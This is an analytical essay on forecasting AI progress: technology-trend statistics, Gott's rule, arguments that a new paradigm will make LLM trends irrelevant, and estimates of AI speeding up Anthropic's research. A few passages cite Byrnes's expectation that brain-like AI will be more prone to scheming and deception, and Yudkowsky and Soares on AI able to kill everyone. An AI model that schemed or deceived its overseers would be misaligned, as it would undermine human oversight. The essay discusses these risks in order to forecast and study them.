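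The memory-chip row is probably the most suitable for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. For the fastest, a typical shock equals roughly three-quarters of a year's progress. But no technology in their data improved nearly as fast as the time horizon, so applying the memory-chip row to AI is also an extrapolation.

### How often progress jumps

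A huge leap has almost no chance of happening in a random walk with small yearly shocks. The research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) to find out whether AI might make one on the way to human-level ability.

AI Impacts (2019) gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps from Facebook, Quora, a bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, so its sample was not random. It measured each jump in years by calculating how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate and subtracting the time that had passed. For example, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of 11 more doublings, or over 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

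*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another 53 brought smaller or less certain jumps. About 32% of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, which Grace treats as an upper limit because the group had searched for them. On average, a trend had about one such jump every thousand years.

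In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged that 12 had a big discontinuity and guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those, or four in 50. Sempere raised the probability to about 30% for AI, but admitted that this adjustment had no principled basis.

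Neither survey is very informative about the time horizon, because years of earlier progress are an awkward unit for something that improves so quickly. AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. At METR's old doubling time of seven months, ten years is 17 doublings, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 2,000 years of work. If the next model's horizon jumped from 27 hours to a full working year, AI Impacts would score that as less than four years of progress and not count it as substantial.

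Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant, and they were common. Grace found at least one sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought someone should check it, but it agrees with what Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

A few of the jumps were also predictable from another measure. Aeroplanes got faster year by year from 1903, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone who plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes, instead of the transatlantic record, could have predicted the jump.

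### Every exponential ends

The usual objection to extrapolating AI progress is that exponential growth can't continue forever and eventually flattens into an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts this but replies that it doesn't help predict when growth will slow.

Alexander gives examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates would stop falling, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected solar installation to level off, but it kept growing. Alexander's top example is the failed S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data.

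Mistakes in the other direction are just as easy to collect. *Generalizing from One Trend* cites *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that predicted a huge rise in share prices shortly before the dot-com crash, and Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Such lists can't show which mistake is more common, because their compilers chose cases by their outcomes.

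Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are better evidence. If technologies usually levelled off soon after a forecast, extrapolations would have predicted too much progress on average. The hindcasts showed no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, real progress was somewhat slower than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this. The S-curve objection therefore seems weak against a forecast for 2027 and stronger against one for 2040. One reservation is that Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies that failed to improve.

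The trend may also slow gradually. Ge and colleagues extended their model, in which two abilities multiply together, to several components that level off in turn. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing only after the last one has. If four components contribute equally to a doubling time of 3.6 months, the doubling time rises to 4.8 months after one levels off and to 7.2 months after two have. A forecaster who tracked each component separately might notice the slowdown before it was obvious in the overall curve.

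Alexander agrees that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what produces it. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, and stopped near 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have worked out how fast ramjets could go, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for a successor.

### Guessing from a trend's age

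Alexander suggests that someone who rejects all such models could use a trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. If the era of scaling began in 2019, the trend is seven years old, and Alexander calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two years.

The calculation follows a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seven-year-old trend will reach nine years if that share is at most 7/9, which has a probability of 7/9, or 78%. In general, something of age *a* lasts at least *b* more years with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

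Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves, who recounts this in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, still thinks the reasoning is wrong.

Caves (2008) points out that the argument about a random moment applies to something whose age we don't know. Once we know the age, the answer depends on how long we expected such things to last beforehand. Gott's rule follows only if the prior probability of a total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*², which favours no particular timescale. For most things, we already have some idea of the timescale. In 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs older than ten that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance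 of living that long, but Gott declined the bets, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives a better justification for the rule. The paper is named after the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. Suppose a trend has the same risk *k* of ending each year, but we don't know *k* and consider every value from zero to some maximum *K* equally likely. The chance of surviving *t* years is the average of *e*^(−*kt*) over those values, which is close to 1/(*Kt*) once *Kt* is large. The chance that a seven-year-old trend reaches nine is then (1/9)/(1/7), which is 7/9 again. The chance of lasting longer rises with age because each year the trend survives is evidence that its risk was low all along, not because the risk falls over time.

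The 22% figure also depends on what Alexander means by saying that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it has already. It is correct if the average is the median. Ord shows that if the mean future duration equals the past duration, the chance of surviving two more years is (7/9)², or 60%, so the chance of ending within two years is 40%.

The starting date matters at least as much. Alexander says the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed shape, and the time horizon appears to have changed slope around April 2024. By the simple rule, a trend that has lasted 2.6 years has a 43% chance of changing within two more, and a 23% chance of changing before September 2027. A seven-year-old trend has a 10% chance of changing by then. These figures also count a change to faster growth, which would make the working month arrive sooner.

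Forecasters do know some timescales for AI, such as those set by limits on the length of training runs and on the leading companies' share of the world's chips. By Caves's standard, the rule is therefore a poor way to forecast AI. It works better for Alexander's narrower purpose of asking people who say the trend is about to stop to give a reason.

### Analogy as the prior

All these methods rely on the assumption that AI belongs in a class with other technologies. Nagy and colleagues explicitly treat the costs of all technologies as results of the same general process with different parameters, so that each technology is like a draw from one collection. Farmer and Lafond make a similar assumption. This is the same-kind premise, applied across transistors, polystyrene and AI instead of across successive AI models. Forecasters who extend AI's own curve to avoid analogies therefore still need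 an analogy to estimate how uncertain the extension is.

A forecaster can use the average rate of improvement in a class of technologies as a prior, then revise it with the technology's own data. Across Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, yearly rates of improvement have a standard deviation of about 0.15, roughly the same as that of the yearly shocks to solar costs. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, the forecaster should therefore give *m* years of solar data a weight of *m*/(*m* + 1), which is half after one year and five-sixths after five.

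A technology's own record therefore soon becomes the main guide to how fast it is improving. The record takes much longer to reveal how often the trend breaks, because a series with one or two breaks gives only one or two observations. Gott's rule also relies on a comparison, even though it doesn't involve any other technology. It places the trend among things with no typical lifespan, which can be badly wrong, as the example of the dogs shows.

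Using other technologies in this way limits the case for relying on AI's own trends but doesn't defeat it. The analogy has little effect on the central date of September 2027, but it largely determines how wide a range to put around that date. It is also a better kind of analogy than "AI is like electricity", because it draws on dozens of cases and has been tested on thousands of forecasts. Hanson asked for abstractions with this sort of record. However, the tests used the cost of a unit of a product, such as a watt of solar capacity, while the time horizon measures what a product can do.

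The forecaster still has to choose which technologies to compare with AI. Chips improved quickly and fairly steadily. Energy technologies varied. Solar modules became about 2,300 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, coal showed no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. Software seems closest to AI, but Farmer and Lafond's data include no software. AI Impacts studied trends in chess programs and image recognition and found no substantial jump in either, but these are only two cases.

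Dividing AI progress into parts may work better than looking for one class of technology that fits all of it. The price of computing fits with chips, while building data centres and power supplies is more like building energy projects. There is no comparable database for better algorithms and training methods, although they caused much of the acceleration since 2024.

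## Judging the claim that a new kind of AI will make current trends irrelevant

Records of older technologies can help forecasters judge the next change in AI only if it resembles earlier ones. Some prominent researchers expect the next one to be much bigger. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can, will come from a method unlike the one behind today's large language models (LLMs). If so, measurements of LLMs may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive and what it will be like.

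### Who expects a different method

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the most radical case. He argues that a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence must exist, because the brain has one. The instructions for building a brain fit in the small human genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. He thinks imitating human text, the source of most of LLMs' ability, makes them capable quickly but gives them no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. He predicts that LLMs will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.

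Byrnes still held this view in 2026, although he admitted that LLMs had come further than he would have guessed. In a note added to the essay in July, he called the common picture of algorithmic progress as a long series of improvements somewhat misleading. He thinks any truth in it comes from LLMs' reliance on data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, because most of the efficiency gain they could explain came from two changes whose benefits grew with compute.

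Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs. According to Smith (2025) in Fortune, the company wants to build world models, systems that understand physics and have lasting memory. A world model predicts the results of an action, so a system can use it to plan. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that LeCun, in a talk, had called the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS".

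French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) covers a later talk in which LeCun granted that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but called them useless for video and industrial sensor data. He said this was why there were no domestic robots or "level five" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). They fall short of level five but are closer to it than LeCun's remark suggests.

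Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs stop learning once their makers release them. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarizes Sutton's view that AI will need a new architecture to learn on the job, however much companies scale up LLMs, and that this architecture will make LLMs obsolete. In 2026 Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and they described their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A network that learns from one new example at a time tends to lose much of what it knew. Sutton wants to give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and to keep adding units with random weights and testing them through further training. He hopes this will produce far better continual learning within a couple of years.

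Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* reports his view that adding compute and data alone no longer guarantees progress. He points out that models do well on hard benchmarks yet fail at basic tasks, and that people learn far more efficiently. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and might soon unveil its product. Gilad's Hebrew article *Investment from Nvidia and a Launch Date* (2026) adds that SSI wants to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to each user in real time.

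### Three claims that people run together

"Current trends are irrelevant" can mean that the trends will stop, that they will continue but not for the systems that matter, or that new systems will start far above the trend lines.

Sutskever and Sutton come closest to saying that the trends will stop. Sutton thinks LLMs will run short of human text, and he calls synthetic training data a big mistake because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. But the best measured time horizon kept rising, from about 5 hours in late 2025, when Sutskever gave his view, to about 27 hours in November 2026. Companies also changed their training methods in that year, so Sutskever could still be right that extra compute alone would not have produced this increase.

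LeCun mainly objects that the trends concern the wrong systems, and Byrnes makes the same objection. Byrnes used to say that LLMs would "plateau", but he apologizes for the word in a note to his essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He explains that a chess engine would level off at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. If the engine solved 60%, then 90%, then 99% of the puzzles but none of the trivia, its total score would go from 30% to 45% to 49.5%. A forecaster who saw only the totals would think the engine had nearly stopped improving, although it had just cut its chess errors by nine-tenths.

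If Byrnes and LeCun are right about this, September 2027 could still be the right date for AI to complete METR tasks that take a person a working month, because those tasks are software work with clear answers, which both expect LLMs to be good at. But it would be a mistake to read it as a date for AGI.

Of the four, only Byrnes argues at length that the new systems will start far above the curve. He expects them to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence (AI much better than people at essentially everything) within two years, and possibly within a week.

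Each claim weakens different evidence:

| Evidence | LLMs stop improving | LLMs improve but never become general | New systems start far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and investment | Chips remain, but investors may stop buying more | Useful if the new systems also need many chips | Useful unless they need very few |
| Growth of the time horizon | Misleading after the stop | Good guide to METR's tasks, poor guide to AGI | Misses the jump |
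| Observed behaviour of models | Good guide to models still in use | Good guide to LLMs only | Poor guide to the new systems |

The compute trend is the most likely to carry over to a new kind of AI, because people looking for new methods want the same chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* reported one such case in July 2026. Sutton uses a hardware trend to predict when his own alternative will be practical. Oak Lab's target is a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, which Javed considers impossible with current technology. Sutton replies that if chips keep doubling in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20.

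Byrnes is the exception. He thinks one gaming graphics card may be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute companies were using for LLMs in 2022. With Chinchilla as the 2022 reference, that is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly twice what Marin used to train one of its small pilot models. A card performing 10^14 operations a second would finish in about ten weeks. If he is right, the number of data centres has little to do with when AGI arrives.

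Behaviour is the least likely to carry over, because it depends on details of training that a new method would change. LeCun and Byrnes agree about this but draw opposite conclusions. In a talk transcribed in the Language Log post *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says the new systems should be safe by design, while LLMs depend on fine-tuning. Byrnes expects the new systems to be much more prone to scheming and deception, because they won't learn by imitating people. So anyone who sets aside the record of today's models needs a separate argument for expecting their successors to behave better or worse.

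### Where a new method would start

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues against people who think that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule he also applied to the age of trends gives a 50% chance of an equally big discovery within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. The rule is as weak here as it was for trends, but Alexander uses it only to show that AGI could need a new paradigm without being many decades away.

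Alexander's more important argument is that companies already have the chips to give a new method enormous amounts of compute at once. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. While LLMs keep improving, companies have little reason to gamble on anything else. If LLMs stop improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, and then progress at the old rate from wherever LLMs stopped. The existing trend would therefore still be the best forecast.

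The history of earlier changes only partly supports Alexander. After most of the big ones, progress sped up instead of continuing at the old rate, and Go programs stalled for two or three years before AlphaGo. The ready supply of chips also makes a jump more likely, for a reason he doesn't discuss.

Suppose a new method has a scaling exponent 1.5 times that of LLMs. In small experiments at 10^20 FLOP, it needs ten times as much compute as an LLM to get the same result, so it looks like a failure. But its relative efficiency grows with the square root of compute. It matches LLMs at 10^22 FLOP and is about 300 times as efficient at 10^27 FLOP. A company that went straight from small experiments to its largest cluster would get results far above the trend. If the exponent were only 1.15 times that of LLMs, the new method would barely have caught up at 10^27 FLOP. Real scaling curves may also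 bend over a range of seven orders of magnitude.

The jump Byrnes predicts doesn't depend on large computing clusters. He argues that LLMs get human-level knowledge from text, while a brain-like system has to start from nothing, and whatever gets it to human level should take it further. He thinks going from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

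His model for this is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. DeepMind's training curve for a close relative, AlphaGo Zero, shows it rising from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to beyond the best in about 25 hours. However, Go programs as a group took years to get from strong amateur play to beating champions, because researchers had to find the method first and the early versions were worse.

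Critics of Byrnes's essay expect the same with brain-like AI. They argue that long before someone could train it on a gaming card, someone else could train a clumsier version in a data centre, or combine parts of it with an LLM. As a small example of such a mixture, Javed notes that the coding company Cursor already updates the weights of its autocomplete model from batches of user data, which is a crude form of continual learning. Byrnes answers that the transition would be slow only if some bottleneck kept already impressive systems from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Inefficient early algorithms seem a plausible bottleneck, since LLMs have needed years of work to make their algorithms more efficient.

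He also concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. These show that such breakthroughs happen, but a few hand-picked cases don't show that a breakthrough to a new kind of AI is likely.

### What a height on the curve means

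Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the curves for a different reason. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been steady for many years will often stay steady for another year or two. But they argue that the line doesn't show what will happen in the world when it reaches a certain height, which is what people usually want to know. Nobody knew which level of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, would go with which level of chess until they ran the model. For the same reason, nobody knows which height goes with the ability to kill everyone.

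Researchers have since measured some links of this kind, with mixed results. LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 models to begin doing arithmetic. If training compute grew at its recent rate, a forecaster who applied GPT-3's threshold to LaMDA would have been about a year too early. Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in ability, as they did with Gopher and Chinchilla.

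Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between their capabilities index and the time horizon. It has held up better, giving a value close to METR's November result. So if new models are similar to earlier ones, "nobody knows" is too strong a claim about an ability that the earlier models already have to some degree.

The objection is much stronger for abilities that no model has come near. Forecasters can't fit a curve to AI running a large company alone, let alone overpowering humanity, because they have no examples of either. Even between METR's tasks and a company's own work, there was a gap of perhaps tenfold or more that nobody could have predicted from the chart.

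A new method would make some, but not all, of these links useless. A world model trained only on video has no loss on text, so its makers could not place it on the loss curve. If it could write software, METR could still measure its time horizon.

### Whether any evidence could count against the claim

Skeptics of AI risk often complain that the claim "AI is different" can be used to dismiss any evidence. If they cite earlier technologies that proved less dangerous than people feared, defenders of the claim reply that superintelligence is unlike any technology. If they cite the mostly good behaviour of current models, the reply is that future systems will be of another kind. If they name an obstacle, the reply is that a clever enough system will get around it. Because nobody has specified the future system, defenders can say it differs in whatever way suits their argument.

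This is a fair complaint about the bare claim. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 30%. If every observation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the probability stays at 30% whatever happens.

The claim is easier to test when the people making it name a mechanism and predict which way the evidence should move. Sutton and Byrnes both think that LLMs can't build up new knowledge in their weights as they work. Byrnes guesses that if someone spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, an LLM would be worse at using it than its inventor. A more useful test would compare the LLM with a programmer who is also new to the language. If Sutton and Byrnes are right, the LLM might match the programmer on day-long tasks but fall behind over a month, even if it keeps up on month-long projects in an ordinary language. If the gap doesn't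 widen with time, this limitation matters less than they think.

Before the test, a forecaster could put the probability that the mechanism is real at 30%. They could also estimate that an LLM has a 20% chance of keeping up by 2028 if the mechanism is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. The probability that the mechanism is real would then fall to about 9% if an LLM keeps up and rise to about 77% if none does.

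To show that a problem can resist great effort and still have a simple answer, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's LLM, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). This counts against the idea that imitating human text limits LLMs to roughly what people already know.

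Sutton can explain the proof more easily. He says that current AI can plan in mathematics and board games because the rules are known exactly, but that it can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world and then plan with them. This explanation is testable, because it implies that LLMs will keep doing worse where they have to discover the rules. If they start to succeed there too, he shouldn't be able to save the theory by redefining "rules".

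Byrnes's claim about the jump is much harder to test. He expects the new systems to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence, so unimpressive results today don't count against the claim. They also don't support it, because most research ideas never become impressive.

### Where a new method would show up first

The earliest useful sign would be small experiments in which a new method improves faster with compute than LLMs do, even if it starts out worse. In the example with the exponent of 1.5, researchers could measure the steeper slope at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, long before a company built a large model. The main series would not show these results because they track the most capable models. Funding may come earlier, but it is a weaker sign. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, but Japan's Fifth Generation project was also well funded and fell short of its goals.

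If a new kind of AI had made current trends irrelevant, Epoch AI's data on training compute would show a model far stronger than expected from its compute. That evidence might take months to appear, if it appeared at all, because the leading companies now disclose little about their training runs.

A jump could appear in METR's chart or the ECI within weeks of a public release, but a single model's jump would have to be large to be convincing. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its estimated horizon. A new model that far above the trend would be about 2.5 doublings, or nine months, ahead of it. A much smaller jump could be measurement error.

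A change in slope takes longer to recognize than a one-time jump. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months, the horizon would take about nine months to get 2.5 doublings ahead of the old trend, and by then it would have grown about 30-fold. Testing several models on the same tasks would reveal the change sooner. Eleven months after o1-preview, Redwood Research still thought that reasoning models might have brought only a one-time jump.

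Evaluators usually test a model around its release and then move on to the next one, so their existing measurements won't show continual learning. They could easily detect it by testing the same system again a month later on new tasks of equal difficulty. A frozen model would score about the same, and a continual learner should score higher.

If Byrnes is right, none of the series will show the new kind of AI before it becomes superintelligent. He expects developers to reach superintelligence while they are still testing and exploring, before they release a product that METR or Epoch AI could measure. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to test and control this kind of AI while it still looks unimpressive.

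## Allowing for AI that speeds up its own development

Byrnes predicts a jump that would come from outside the measured trends. Other forecasters expect the trends themselves to steepen, because AI is starting to do the research that improves each new model. The rate of progress would then depend partly on how capable AI already is, and a straight-line extrapolation would leave out that effect.

### How the level can change the slope

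Let *Q* be the quantity a forecaster wants to predict and *r* its growth rate. If *r* never changes, *Q* grows exponentially. If better AI speeds up research, *r* depends on *Q*. A simple version is

*r* = *r*₀(*Q*/*Q*₀)^*f*

where *Q*₀ and *r*₀ are today's values and *f* is the strength of the feedback. When *f* is zero, growth is exponential. When *f* is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and after *t* months

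*Q* = *Q*₀ / (1 − *f r*₀*t*)^(1/*f*)

The formula gives an infinite *Q* after 1/(*f r*₀) months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, has to slow growth before then.

For a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, *r*₀ is about 0.19 a month. If *f* is 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last. The table shows how many months after November 2026 the horizon reaches each length. In the last column, a bottleneck stops the growth rate from rising once it has doubled.

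| Horizon | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 34 | 17 | 20 |

AI that helps with research doesn't guarantee a positive *f*, because the research may get harder. Suppose staff and chips stay fixed, and the growth rate is proportional to *L*^*a* × *Q*^(−*b*), where *L* is research labour, including the work AI does, *a* is how much extra labour helps when there are no extra chips, and *b* is how quickly good ideas run out. If labour grows in proportion to *Q*^*c* as AI improves, then *f* = *ac* − *b*. With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, *f* is 0.25 if *b* = 0.25, but −0.1 if *b* = 0.6. In the second case, progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research.

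### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for just over eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

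Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They relied partly on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

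Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean the real acceleration is smaller than it looks, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

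METR's time horizons provide a rough check. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast, the horizon's doubling time should fall by nearly half. The estimates show no such drop. METR's was 89 days for 2024 and 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found 110 days (3.6 months) in November. The comparison is weak, because the tasks changed and the November tests covered only public models. But the 110-day figure already includes any speed-up that has reached public models, so a forecaster who shortened it because of METR's assessment would risk counting the same acceleration twice.

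*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

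### From a doubled pace to tenfold research speed

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra assumes that progress depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Training compute did not grow any faster, so algorithms had to supply all the extra progress. If they used to supply half of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), they must now be improving three times as fast. If they used to supply two-thirds, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Her estimate is therefore 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

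Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute kept growing at its usual rate, labour would have to increase 4- to 9-fold to make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster.

Finally, she assumes that ideas are getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic hires people at about the same rate as before. AI therefore has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the speed-up may need to be about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. A tenfold speed-up would mean that each researcher could think, type and do everything else ten times as fast.

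Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they answered informal Slack polls by voting with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value.

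Small changes in Cotra's inputs greatly change the result. If overall progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms had to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the labour speed-up falls to about threefold before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is closer to the July estimate by Kwa (2026), who looked at Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good as before, coding agents had sped up researchers more than twofold in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagreed.

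Forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

Cotra's second step depends on experiment compute growing at its usual rate, and METR's public findings don't establish that. The only compute METR ruled out as a cause was training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips for experiments.

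Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs increase *K*-fold, progress also speeds up *K*-fold, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI. The formula also removes the squaring from Cotra's argument, so a twofold to threefold labour speed-up would be enough.

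Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic moved that many chips to experiments, which would have left fewer for training and for customers. And if the extra chips were useful only because AI had produced more ideas to test, METR could reasonably credit AI with their effect as well. But a forecast still needs to distinguish the effect of AI labour from the effect of extra chips, because a company that runs more copies of a model to get more labour needs chips for those copies as well as for the experiments.

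The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for limited compute. Suppose an experiment used to take ten days, with six days of work and four of waiting for the chips to run. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the experiment takes 4.6 days, so research goes 2.2 times as fast. If AI makes the work a hundred times faster, research still goes only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's square-root rule gives 3.2 and 10 times instead. Its result is less than 50% higher at the speed-up Cotra infers for today, but four times as high after another tenfold increase. Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments side by side, but that takes more chips.

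Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strictest bottleneck views, because extra labour roughly doubled the pace without faster growth in compute. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about the experiments. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and that some algorithms can only be discovered at larger scales. He concludes that the feedback could turn out either way. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

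### A jump, a steeper line or a curve

A feedback loop should make the index rise at an ever-increasing rate. METR's main analysis has one steady rate before October 2025 and a faster one afterwards, which could also result from a one-time change.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. A jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to benefit from Mythos, gave 1.69. dprkay suspects that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which is what feedback would produce, but also says the pattern could be noise.

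Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change in the trend's slope, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. If so, people outside the company can't use new releases to find out promptly whether progress is accelerating.

The choice of curve can also rule out some forecasts in advance. When Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated, two of its curves, a quadratic and a line with a logarithmic term, could bend upwards but not downwards. This was reasonable for a test of acceleration, but a forecast made by extending either curve could not show a slowdown.

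### One parameter and two decades

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a model that uses assumptions like these to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the January note for METR, Kwa gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for this milestone, and that range comes from a single parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor".

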